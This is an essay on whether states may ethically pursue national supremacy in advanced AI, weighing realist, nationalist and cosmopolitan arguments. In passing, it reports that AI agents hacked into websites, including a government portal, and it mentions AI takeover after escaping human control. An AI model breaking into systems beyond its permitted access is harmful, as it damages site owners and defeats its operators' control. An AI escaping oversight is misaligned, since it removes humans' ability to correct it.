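# The Ethics of Pursuing National Supremacy in Advanced AI

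## What it means for a state to seek supremacy in AI

A state has national supremacy in artificial intelligence (AI) when its AI gives it an advantage so large that the rest of humanity, even acting together, could not resist it. Being ahead in chips, models or revenue is far from enough. The governments of the United States and China treat advanced AI as a field of competition between nations, and some people who write about that competition expect the winner to hold power that no state has held before. Whether a state may seek such power is a moral question that draws on the ethics of war and international relations, with their very old arguments about survival and what states owe foreigners, and on a much newer debate about how to develop AI safely.

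*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in all cognitive domains. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the US government has recently begun using the term more broadly. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) describes "super intelligence" as his administration's preferred name for AI of any kind. When an American official now claims that the country leads in superintelligence, the claim is about present-day AI.

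Alignment means making an AI system act as its designers or users intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A system that carried out a government's plan of conquest would be well aligned, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of aligned AGI as a separate catastrophe from a takeover by AI that has escaped human control.

The term "decisive strategic advantage", or "decisive advantage" for short, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". A company could in principle hold such an advantage. National supremacy in AI means that a state holds it through AI.

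### Lead, deterrence and supremacy

An AI race is a competition in which states or firms speed up AI development mainly to beat a rival, and accept less safety as a result. Talk of "winning" such a race conflates three aims.

A state may have any of three aims in pursuing advanced AI. The first is to stay ahead, with better models, more computing power or a larger share of the market than anyone else. The countries behind lose rank and perhaps money, but they keep their armies and their independence, and they may overtake the leader later. The second is to deter attack, which takes enough strength that an attacker would lose more than it could gain. A state can have that strength without being first in anything, and several states can have it at once, as the nuclear powers do. The third, and the only one that amounts to supremacy, is to be able to impose its will on everyone else. Rivals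 cannot share supremacy, and it ends deterrence for all but the holder, because other countries cannot deter an attack if the supreme state can block their retaliation.

In practice, a state that sincerely wants only to be safe may still move towards supremacy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists military technologies that forecasters expect from advanced AI, including defences that stop weapons of mass destruction well enough to undermine mutually assured destruction. A government might build such defences purely to protect its own cities, but its rivals would still lose their deterrent.

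Describing AI competition as a race also pushes states toward seeking supremacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line. There is no race for gross domestic product, for example, because no level of it ends the contest. In AI, a decisive advantage would end the contest, and they can find nothing else that clearly would. If they are right, a government that wants only a lead is wrong to call its effort a race.

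### What governments have declared

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* on January 23, 2025. Its second section makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote prosperity, security and human flourishing. The statement of purpose uses the milder phrase "retain global leadership". The order defines artificial intelligence but not dominance. The best clue to its meaning is the verb "sustain", because a country can sustain only what it already has, and in January 2025 the United States had a lead. Read this way, the order supports the first aim. However, it also calls for the United States to "enhance" its dominance, and it does not specify how much would be enough.

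The order called for a plan, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July with stronger language. In its preamble, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", and a later passage on the armed forces refers to maintaining "global military preeminence". Breaking Defense, a military trade publication, read the document as framing AI as a "winner-take-all competition between great powers". The plan's rhetoric supports that reading. A position can be unchallenged because nobody wants to challenge it, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could, but the distinction will reassure few readers abroad.

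Most of the plan's proposals would yield a lead rather than supremacy. They include lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, American chip factories, exports of American AI to friendly countries and tighter controls to keep advanced chips from adversaries. According to the plan, whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will be able to set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, which fairly describes a strong incumbent. The plan's historical model is the space race, which the United States won without gaining the power to dictate to the Soviet Union. Some proposals are defensive, such as data centres that can withstand the most capable state attackers, or screening to stop the synthesis of dangerous pathogens. The White House also expects the risks in America's most advanced models to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will possess "in the near future". That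 is hard to reconcile with any hope of supremacy, because a state does not have a decisive advantage over rivals who are about to catch up.

It is also unclear whose dominance the plan is meant to secure. The race is for "the United States and its allies" to win, and Washington has been building that alliance. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reports that the United States and nine partner countries signed a declaration in November 2026 on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Yet the United States exports AI partly to keep allies from depending on a rival's technology, and allies who build on American chips and models depend on America instead. These allies can share in a lead, but if the United States ever gained a decisive advantage, they would be among those unable to resist it.

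The ambiguity may exist because nobody has decided what winning would be for, not because anyone is hiding a plan. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) observe that even after the Action Plan, a comprehensive national strategy for AI was receiving relatively little attention.

China's goal is older. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed for China to be in step with advanced levels by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and by 2030 reach "world-leading levels" generally and become "the world's primary AI innovation center". The 2030 targets include a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, leading research and training centres and a fuller body of AI law. All this describes a lead, and none of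 the 2030 objectives is a power over other states. The same plan concedes a gap in basic theory and high-end chips. It also supports deterrence, through its aim to "elevate national defense strength". Two phrases are vague. "World-leading levels" could mean being ahead of everyone or being among the leaders, and the aim to occupy the "commanding heights of AI technology" borrows a military image without stating what the heights would command.

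A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants from superintelligence now, and newer statements don't make its aims clear. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a policy for 2025 to 2035, is mostly about spreading AI through the economy and society. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But a country in second place has reason to say this regardless of what it would do if it were ahead.

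### Whether AI could give one state a decisive advantage

No state has a decisive advantage in late 2026, and superintelligence in the technical sense remains hypothetical. The United States and China dominate the field. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 percent. Private firms, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, do most of the frontier work, and their products already have military uses. Anthropic's model Claude supported American operations in Iran even while the Pentagon was in open dispute with the company. Developers do not fully control their systems. According to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out online tasks by themselves, hacked into websites including an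 Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents.

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct a three-step argument from the writings of people who believe one state could achieve supremacy in AI. First, AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research. Progress is then no longer limited by the speed of human researchers, so whoever reaches this point first pulls away, and a lead of months may be enough. Second, the leader applies its AI to weapons and industry, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, very large drone swarms, and automated factories. Third, it uses this superiority, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

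The argument depends heavily on its first step and on what "pulling away" means. Suppose capability doubles every three months for everyone and the follower is six months behind. The leader is then four times as capable, and that ratio stays the same for as long as both keep doubling at that rate, even though the absolute gap grows. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month delay makes the leader sixty-four times as capable. The argument therefore works only if progress keeps getting faster and the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's results.

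Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Segal notes that new capabilities may require unpredictable breakthroughs and meet unexpected bottlenecks. Mazarr and Agachi expect AI to separate strong states from weak ones, but perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. One group of experts in the survey by Amadori and colleagues thinks AI will transform work without ever producing a military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. Others accept nearly all of the argument but object that the leader would lose control of its own superintelligence, leaving no state supreme.

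None of this shows that a decisive advantage is impossible, and the moral question matters even without proof that one is possible, because governments act on what they believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state has an incentive to start a preventive war if it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Such a war could start even if the belief were false.

### Prudence, permission and the stages of supremacy

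Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly address the prudential question of whether racing serves the interests of the state that races. Using game-theoretic payoff tables, they argue that it does not, for any state. In their view, racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, the value of winning is doubtful, and cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, offers most of the benefits at much lower risk. Whether a state is morally permitted to race is a separate question. They say that on a cosmopolitan view, the answer depends on whether that state's victory would be much better for the world, and they hold that their arguments count against racing by this standard too.

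The two questions can still have different answers. Conquest has sometimes benefited the conqueror, but that never made it right. A foolish choice can also be permissible, as when a person gambles with his own money. But a state that races gambles with other people's lives, so if racing is foolish, it is also very hard to excuse. Some moral views do not judge a race by its consequences for the world. Someone who thinks that nobody may hold unchecked power over a foreign people will object to supremacy even where it makes that people richer and safer.

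Arguments about supremacy also differ in whether they concern seeking it, holding it or using it. The added danger of hurried development is a reason against seeking supremacy, and it applies to the states that lose the race as much as to the winner. It is not an objection to a state that gained supremacy slowly and safely. An objection to unchecked power applies to holding supremacy, and would require even that careful state to give up some of its power. An objection to conquest or coercion applies only to certain uses, and a supreme state could meet it by refraining from them. Justifications are limited in the same way. Showing that a government would use supremacy well does not show that it may expose the world to a dangerous race to gain it.

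One proposal shows how hard it can be to separate the stages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast has reportedly been influential in American policy circles, suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference if they accept limits on their AI. The deal would involve no fighting, but it would work because, as he puts it, "their only option is to come to the table". Whether this counts as using supremacy or only holding it determines which objections the proposal has to meet.

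### Four positions

Realists hold that power and survival, not ordinary morality, govern relations between great powers, so a state able to gain supremacy does no wrong by trying. Nationalists accept that morality binds states, but believe a government has special obligations to its own citizens, strong enough to justify seeking supremacy if their safety depends on it. Defenders of democratic dominance care most about who wins, and would permit a democracy to seek supremacy because the alternative may be a world under authoritarian rule. Cosmopolitans hold that all people have equal moral worth, wherever they live, and conclude that no state may seek such power over the rest.

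These positions differ on what a state may do because a rival is racing, and on whether the race is an emergency grave enough to suspend limits that otherwise hold. They also differ on whether the racing states may impose the race's risks on countries that build no frontier AI. Even if the winner turned out to be kind, they would differ on whether living at its mercy is itself a wrong, and on whether one nation may choose the values that guide the most powerful AI systems. The last question is what an individual scientist or engineer owes, and to whom, when a state asks for help in winning.

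## The realist view that morality does not bind rival great powers

"Realism" can refer to at least three different claims. The first is that states do not in fact obey morality when their power is at stake. The second is that morality cannot require anything of states, because no government stands above them. The third is that leaders have a duty to put the survival of their state above their private conscience. Writers often slide from one claim to another, although it is easy to hold one and reject the rest. A pacifist, for example, may accept the first and reject the other two. Anyone who accepts the third concedes that international politics involves duties.

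### How states behave

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry against the small island of Melos, a colony of its rival Sparta that had at first stayed neutral. The Athenian historian Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys neither claim a right to their empire nor accuse the Melians of any wrong. They say that right is only in question between equals in power, "while the strong do what they can ...". The Melians offer to remain neutral, but the envoys refuse because Athens' subjects would take a neutral island as a sign of weakness. The envoys also say that gods and men rule wherever they can by a necessary law of their nature, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. Melos refused to submit, and after a siege Athens killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 colonists.

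The Athenian envoys describe how power works and openly decline to justify it. Even if every state would conquer Melos given the chance, that would not make the conquest permissible.

John Mearsheimer, the political scientist best known for this kind of realism today, describes great powers in similarly broad terms. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he writes that every great power ultimately aims to "maximize its share of world power and eventually dominate the system". He attributes this aim to the fact that states have no higher authority to turn to when they are in trouble, and all of them have some ability to attack. He also thinks states should act as his theory predicts, but he means this as advice on how to survive.

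Much of the historical record fits the realist description. Kennan (1985), in *Morality and Foreign Policy*, noted that Washington answered the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan with sanctions but had reacted little to a similar Chinese action in Tibet. Kennan, an American diplomat sympathetic to realism, suspected that something other than principle explained the difference. The years from 1945 to 1949 fit less well. The United States alone had the atomic bomb and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls this self-restraint striking. A realist can answer that the American arsenal was small and the Soviet army very large, but this explains the restraint as a judgment about likely losses, which is much weaker than a law of nature.

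### Why anarchy might remove obligations

Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives the best-known argument that there can be no injustice without a government. Hobbes starts from a rough equality. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces with others, so everyone has a similar hope of getting what they want. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Each has reason to distrust the other, and the most reasonable way to be safe is to strike first and master as many people as possible, until one sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". Even people who would be happy with little have to do this, because others enjoy conquest and nobody can survive for long by defence alone. Hobbes concludes that we ought to allow people to seek this mastery over others. He argues that nothing is unjust without law, and that there is no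 law without a common power.

The stopping point in this argument is very close to what we now call a decisive advantage. Hobbes also extends the argument to rulers, who face one another like gladiators with weapons pointed. *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, a scholarly chapter on the passage, counts this standoff between rulers as one of Hobbes's three examples of the state of war, along with civil war and the peoples of America, who he believed had no government.

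But Hobbes gives rulers less freedom than later readers often assume. He says that hostility between rulers does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because rulers protect their subjects' industry by arming themselves. His first law of nature also tells everyone to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it, and his second tells them to give up their right to all things if others will do the same. A government that raced for supremacy without finding out whether its rival would accept limits would therefore break these laws.

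Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, reads Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI as a rejection of the realist belief that conflict is inevitable and that states must therefore arm. She points out that most of the world is at peace most of the time. This is a good reply to the Athenian envoys but not to Hobbes, who thought war was a lasting tendency to fight, even when no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days, even when no rain is falling. The encyclical is more convincing when it denies that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Hobbes shows at most that a frightened person in a lawless place does no injustice by trying to become stronger, which does not establish a right to govern.

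### The argument for seeking AI supremacy

Mearsheimer himself doubts that any state can dominate the world. According to a 2002 review of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* in the magazine *America*, he thinks all states want global hegemony but "the stopping power of water" confines them to their own regions. VQR, an American literary magazine, quotes his conclusion that "the world is condemned to perpetual great-power competition".

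Advanced AI might remove this limit. Oceans obstruct armies, but they do not obstruct cyberattacks, and a defence that could stop nuclear missiles would remove the other main obstacle to world domination. If so, Mearsheimer's reasons for expecting states to seek hegemony would apply to the whole world, and a realist could argue as follows:

1. No world authority can protect a state from its rivals or enforce an agreement to limit AI.
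2. No state can be sure what its rivals intend, or what their future governments will intend.
3. If a rival gains a decisive advantage, the state that comes second keeps its independence only as long as the rival allows, and it can never catch up.
4. A state has no duty to accept that risk if it can avoid it.
5. The only reliable way to avoid it is to gain the decisive advantage first.

Therefore, a state that is able to seek supremacy does no wrong by seeking it.

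The first two premises would apply to any weapon, but the third is specific to AI, because the losers of earlier arms races could usually recover. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The last two premises, which often go unstated, turn a theory about how states behave into a moral permission.

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, supports the premise about intentions, arguing that the limits on what great powers can know of each other's intentions make competition the norm. But if the United States cannot read China's intentions, China cannot read America's either, and it will see an American bid for supremacy as the same danger the argument describes. Ferguson calls Beijing's fear of this rational. He thinks the obvious response would be for China to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the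 Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. If Ferguson is right, the fifth premise is doubtful, because trying to gain the advantage first could provoke a war long before anyone has it.

Under the fourth premise, no state has to stand by while a rival gains the power to destroy it. But a state that pursues supremacy in AI avoids this risk by imposing it on every other country, including those like Brazil and Indonesia that threaten nobody. A realist can accept this and say that no state wrongs another by doing so. In that case, China would not wrong the United States by winning, and Americans who call a Chinese victory unjust would have to give up either that complaint or the realist argument.

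### Who decides what is necessary

The political philosopher Michael Walzer opens his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars* with a reply to realism, much of which concerns Melos. He argues that calling an action "necessary" is a judgment, made for reasons that others can dispute, and that the action seems inevitable only after the decision. The Athenian envoys talk as if necessity left nothing to decide, but the assembly had to decide whether to send the expedition. Its members could have disagreed about whether taking Melos would make the empire safer, whether something less brutal would do as well, and whether the empire was worth keeping if this was what it took. The assembly had shown that such decisions were open to dispute eleven years earlier, when it voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, then met again the next day and narrowly reversed the decision.

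American officials now make claims of necessity about AI. Ferguson quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over". Assessing this claim means judging whether any rival is likely to gain a decisive advantage, what it would do with one, whether American supremacy would prevent this, and whether anything less would. Uncertainty about these four judgments accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 70 percent confident that each supports the claim, given that the earlier ones do. They should then be only about 24 percent confident that supremacy is necessary.

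Governments must act on uncertain judgments all the time, and even a small chance of permanent subjection is very serious. That risk may well justify precautions, and Walzer himself allows for a rare emergency in which ordinary limits give way. But a government that argues from probabilities is defending a choice rather than claiming it had none, and the people on whom it imposes the consequences can ask whether its reasons are good enough.

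### Whether states resemble Hobbes's individuals

In his 1979 book *Political Theory and International Relations*, the philosopher Charles Beitz argued that the comparison between states and individuals without a government holds only under four conditions. States must be the main actors in international politics, have roughly equal power, and be able to run their internal affairs independently of one another. They must also have no reliable expectation that others will follow rules of cooperation without a superior power to enforce them. Beitz thought that actual international relations did not meet these conditions.

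The AI industry gives his doubts some new support. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper for the Washington research organisation CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen note that big technology firms invested more in AI infrastructure in 2025 than the vast majority of states spend on national security. The leading states are not independent either. American AI relies on chip-making expertise in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, while China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of its rare earths. As for compliance, the United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements during the Cold War without a world government to enforce them, although Ferguson describes the early ones as fragile.

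Equality of power matters most for the ethics of supremacy, because Hobbes derives everything else from it. States have never been equal in the way individuals are. Melos could not have destroyed Athens by stealth, and no coalition came to save it. Nuclear weapons brought the great powers closer to the equality Hobbes described, since even the weaker of two nuclear states can usually destroy the stronger.

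Present-day AI could either widen or narrow the advantage of the strong over the weak. Ferguson cites a projection by Anthropic that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But he also fears that AI could help rogue regimes, criminals and psychopaths build biological weapons or attack payment systems, which would make the weak more dangerous to the strong. Even without much help from AI, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, mostly with threats, mines and a few drones, after the United States had killed its supreme leader and devastated its armed forces.

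A decisive advantage would end the equality between states, which creates a problem for the realist who argues from Hobbes. As long as other states can still do serious harm, they can also deter, and supremacy isn't obviously the only route to safety. Once a state has supremacy, it no longer has the fear that excused its behaviour. Hobbes permits mastering others only until no remaining power is a danger, so his argument cannot justify whatever the supreme state does next.

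A Hobbesian might welcome supremacy anyway, because the winner would become the common power the world has lacked. But Hobbes wants a common power because life without one is miserable, and he says that rivalry between states does not cause this misery. Nuclear weapons may have made him wrong about that. Even so, the argument would support a government that protects everyone, so a state that sought only its own safety could not use it.

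### The duty to put the state first

Realists also make a separate claim about what leaders owe the people they represent. Kennan writes that "Government is an agent, not a principal", so it should no more impose its conscience on those people than a lawyer should on a client. It has to look after their military security, the integrity of their political life and their well-being. He argues that these needs "have no moral quality", since they come with being a sovereign state, and that a government needs no moral justification for pursuing them.

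Morgenthau (1978) similarly argues in *Politics Among Nations*, an influential realist textbook, that an individual may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but a state has no right to say this on behalf of the people in its care. He sees successful political action as itself "inspired by the moral principle of national survival", and he calls prudence, meaning the weighing of consequences, the supreme virtue in politics.

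Both writers make moral claims. Agency, care, rights and virtue are moral ideas, and on their view a leader who sacrificed the country to keep a clean conscience would have done something wrong. This position is much more plausible than the claim that nothing is unjust between states. But a duty to other people has limits. A lawyer must put the client first, for example, but may not bribe the judge. Kennan may be right that a nation's need for security is neither good nor bad, but that does little to show which means of meeting it are acceptable. Hunger is also neither good nor bad, and it doesn't justify every way of getting food.

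Kennan exempts governments from moral reproach only if they conceive of national security "reasonably, not extravagantly" and grant the security needs of others the same legitimacy as their own. He adds that in a nuclear age security "can never be more than relative". It is hard to see how national AI supremacy could pass this test, since it would make one state's security as close to absolute as possible by leaving every other state unable to provide any for itself. Kennan also mocked American dreams of "world hegemony" and thought that accepting one's limitations was among the first marks of true morality. He came to regret having favoured the creation of a capacity for secret operations against Stalin's regime, even though he granted that giving up that capacity might leave the country less able to contend with its enemies.

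Morgenthau warns that good intentions are poor evidence of a good policy, since Neville Chamberlain probably had better motives than Churchill but pursued a worse policy. Morgenthau also condemns the belief that one's own nation carries out the moral purposes of the universe, which he thinks has led nations to destroy themselves. A government that sought supremacy because it trusted itself to use that power well would be making both mistakes. Morgenthau expects larger political units to replace the nation state eventually, so he can hardly think that its power is worth preserving at any cost to the people it exists to protect.

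### Realists who oppose a bid for supremacy

Realists also disagree about how much power is enough. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes a split between offensive realists such as Mearsheimer, who think states seek power until they achieve something like hegemony, and defensive realists, who think states stop when they feel reasonably secure. One long-standing reason to stop is that other states tend to combine against any state that looks likely to dominate them. Mearsheimer's own account of history supports this. According to the review in *America*, he thinks the United States entered both world wars and the Cold War to stop another power from dominating Europe or Asia. If the United States sought to dominate the world, every other state would have the same reason to stop it. The Melians similarly warned Athens that attacking one neutral would make enemies of all the others.

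This argument is weaker for AI than it was for empires built with armies. Coalitions take time to form, and a state that pulled ahead within months could be beyond its rivals' reach before they had agreed to act together. The faster rivals expected this to happen, the more reason they would have to attack first, starting the preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

In CSIS's paper, Lonergan and Jensen base their case for restraint on defensive realism. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, that "China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat", and that there will be several centres of AI power, perhaps as there are several nuclear powers. They still want America to strive for global leadership in AI, with heavy domestic investment and light regulation, but this would be a lead rather than supremacy. On their view, a gap between great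 powers matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. Believers in a decisive advantage would accept this test but say that AI will produce such a gap. The dispute is mostly about whether nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, a factual question that neither side can yet answer.

Ferguson argues for restraint on more pessimistic grounds. He thinks AI could be a weapon of mass destruction and that the two superpowers are closer to a crisis over Taiwan than most experts assume. He therefore wants the United States to negotiate AI arms control, as it did over nuclear weapons. He also doubts that the country can afford an uncontrolled arms race, since it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024. Under his proposal, the United States and China would use their joint lead to keep the most dangerous models from everyone else. This would be safer than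 a race for supremacy, but other countries would depend on two powers, when a race might have left them dependent on one. Realist restraint protects great powers from each other, and smaller states benefit only if their safety also serves that purpose.

Only Kennan's realism therefore survives as a moral claim. It holds that leaders must protect the people in their care and recognise that other leaders have the same duty. It permits a state to arm, deter attack and try to keep up with its rivals, but not to make every other people defenceless merely because nobody could punish it for doing so. A realist who still wants supremacy would have to show that the state's own people would otherwise lose their independence, and that neither deterrence nor an agreement would protect them. Even then, the argument would depend on how much more a government owes its citizens than it owes foreigners, which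 anarchy among states does not settle.

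## The nationalist case from duties to fellow citizens

In the version of nationalism that McMahan takes most seriously in *The Limits of National Partiality*, all people have equal worth, but what we owe someone also depends on how we are related to them. Parents who feed their own child first do not claim that the child matters more than other children. The nationalist thinks something similar holds among citizens, and that favouring them is often a duty. Philosophers call duties of this kind special obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* records complaints from insiders, who ask why a relationship should oblige them to do more for someone, and from outsiders, who ask why other people should get more because of it.

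The argument for seeking AI supremacy is roughly that a government holds its powers, including its army, taxes and laws, in trust for the citizens who fund and obey it. If a rival gained a decisive advantage, those citizens could permanently lose their independence, and no other government is responsible for preventing that. On this view, a leader who held back to spare people in other countries some danger would betray her own citizens.

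Unlike the realist, the nationalist can say all this while believing that states have real duties to foreigners. But she must let every other nation put its own citizens first too. McMahan considers the alternative, that only one's own nation may do so, not worth discussing. An American who argues this way must therefore grant that China's leaders owe their citizens just as much as American leaders owe theirs. Both governments could then do their duty and leave both populations less safe. How much the argument justifies depends on where the duties to fellow citizens come from.

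### Shared identity and history

The political philosopher David Miller holds that we may owe more to our compatriots simply because they are our compatriots. He sees a nation as a community whose members recognise one another as members and share a history and a public culture. In his view, membership is part of who they are, and the obligations come with it. Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality*, puts more weight on what the members have done together. Spouses have reason to favour each other because of their history of doing each other good, and citizens who built a public health service together have a similar history on a larger scale.

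McMahan doubts that shared traits can give us duties to fellow citizens. Experimenters have told people that they belong to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen, and that alone made them favour the group's other supposed members. A feeling of closeness is therefore poor evidence of a duty. National character is at best a statistical tendency, so some citizens will lack the virtues their nation prides itself on, and many foreigners will have them. McMahan thinks shared values might permit a little favouritism but cannot require it. Two philosophers do not owe each other anything just because they both prize rational argument, since either could escape the duty by converting to mysticism. Another critic, Nils Holtug, objects that we have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of our compatriots, a point that *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*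 discusses.

Hurka's version is less vulnerable to these objections, because a shared past doesn't depend on what individual citizens are like. But it mostly supports aid and protection, such as pensions, disaster relief and an army that defends the country. Having built a health service together gives Canadians a reason to look after each other in old age, but no reason to put Mexicans in danger.

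McMahan thinks that reciprocity and gratitude are more promising sources of special duties, and a state appeals to the same idea when it asks engineers to repay what it has given them. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, sees a problem with treating a country as a club for mutual benefit. Guest workers who contribute for decades would belong to the club, while people with severe disabilities from birth, who may always receive more than they contribute, would not, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. In the case of AI, the club would also have unlikely members, such as the chip engineers in Taiwan and the Netherlands who do more for American computing power than most Americans do.

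### Shared subjection to one state

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base special duties to fellow citizens on the state instead of the nation. Citizens cannot opt out of their state's laws, which courts, police and prisons enforce. Blake argued in 2001 that this coercion restricts people's autonomy, so a state has to justify it, including how its laws divide wealth, to each person it coerces. Foreigners do not live under those laws and have no claim to that justification. Hoogvliet (2011) builds on Blake in a student thesis, *Patriotic Bias and Institutional Coercion*, and calls this an impartial defence of special duties. The defence does not depend on believing that one's own nation is special.

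Nagel argued in 2005 that a state also makes its laws in its citizens' name, so each citizen is both subject to the laws and a supposed author of them. In his view, the demands of social and economic justice hold only among people who share that relation. He still thinks everyone, wherever they live, has the most basic rights, which are those against violence, enslavement and coercion.

This account is most relevant to how a government shares resources. It could explain why a government should compensate its own citizens before foreigners when AI takes their jobs, or why it should give them a larger share of AI's profits. It is less relevant to protection from foreign attack, and Nagel's universal rights are a direct reason not to harm outsiders.

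The account also weakens a state's case for favoring its own citizens once that state gains supremacy. Hoogvliet claims that a coercive structure already exists at the global level. That is debatable for today's treaties and trade rules, but it would certainly be true if one state could impose its will everywhere. If the United States used a decisive advantage to give orders to Brazil, then by Blake's reasoning it would owe Brazilians the same justification it owes Americans. The difference between citizens and foreigners would justify less and less as the state made more use of its supremacy.

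### A division of responsibility

Goodin derives special duties to compatriots from general duties that everyone owes to everyone. He argues that people carry out these general duties better when particular agents are responsible for particular cases. If hundreds of people on a beach rush in to save one drowning swimmer, they get in each other's way and several may drown, so we appoint a lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient a doctor for similar reasons. Goodin thinks that borders assign people to protectors in much the same way, and that citizenship merely records which state is responsible for whom.

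Of the three accounts, this one gives the clearest support for vigorous protection, but only if everyone has a competent protector. A lawyer may fight for one side without worrying about the other as long as the other side also has a lawyer. Similarly, Goodin says, states that want to press only their own citizens' claims have a duty to make sure that everyone else is represented too. People whose state cannot protect them become the responsibility of all other states.

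A state with national AI supremacy would break this condition, because no other government could protect its own people against that state. Lifeguards may concentrate on their own stretch of beach but may not disable the lifeguards on the next one. Someone who accepts Goodin's account can therefore support a strong national defence and an effort to keep up in AI, while rejecting any attempt to make other states unable to protect their citizens.

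A nationalist may reply that Goodin makes the bond among citizens too thin. McMahan raises this problem for all arguments from efficiency. No parents think their responsibility for their child is an administrative convenience, or that it would end if some other arrangement served children better in general. He adds that efficiency would often require rich people to spend less on those close to them and more on the poor abroad. These are good objections to Goodin's explanation of special duties, but they don't help the case for supremacy much, because the nationalist still needs another ground for permitting harm to outsiders.

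### Why duties to citizens may not excuse harm to foreigners

Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, distinguishes two forms of nationalism. "Common nationalism" gives priority to the interests of one's own state and compatriots, and "lofty nationalism" gives priority to justice at home and to the wrongs that compatriots suffer. Pogge argues that both priorities are limited in scope. A special relationship can increase what we owe the people close to us, but it cannot reduce what we owe everyone else. Suppose a father spends his savings on medicine for his daughter while other sick children go without. Most people would think he does nothing wrong. If he steals the medicine from another child, we may sympathize because he did it for his daughter, but he has still wronged the other child.

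Racing for supremacy is closer to the theft, because the racing state exposes outsiders to a danger it helps create. Pogge was mainly concerned with poverty. Satz (2005), in *What do we owe the global poor?*, criticises his attempt to derive all our obligations to the poor from a duty not to harm them, and disputes how he uses the idea of causal contribution. The causal link is more direct with AI, although a government could still say that its rival would have created the same danger anyway.

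The law supports Pogge's limit more strongly than one might expect. Goodin collected cases in which states may treat their own citizens more harshly than foreigners:

- A state may take a citizen's ship for public purposes if it pays compensation, but it may not normally take a foreigner's on the same terms.
- It may conscript and tax its citizens even if they live abroad. It may not conscript foreign nationals or tax foreigners abroad on what they earn there.
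- It may dam a river at the expense of citizens downstream, or let a factory's fumes damage their property, but not if the river or the fumes cross a border.

Of his examples, nuclear power is the closest to AI. When he wrote, American law capped the liability of civilian reactor operators at $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partially melted down and polluted Canada, that cap would not have applied under international law to damage suffered by Canadians.

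Goodin thinks the natural explanation for this pattern is that citizens share benefits as well as burdens. A conscript gives up some freedom, and in return other conscripts defend him. A law that let AI companies take larger risks with American lives might be defensible as part of such a bargain, but Canadians are not part of that bargain.

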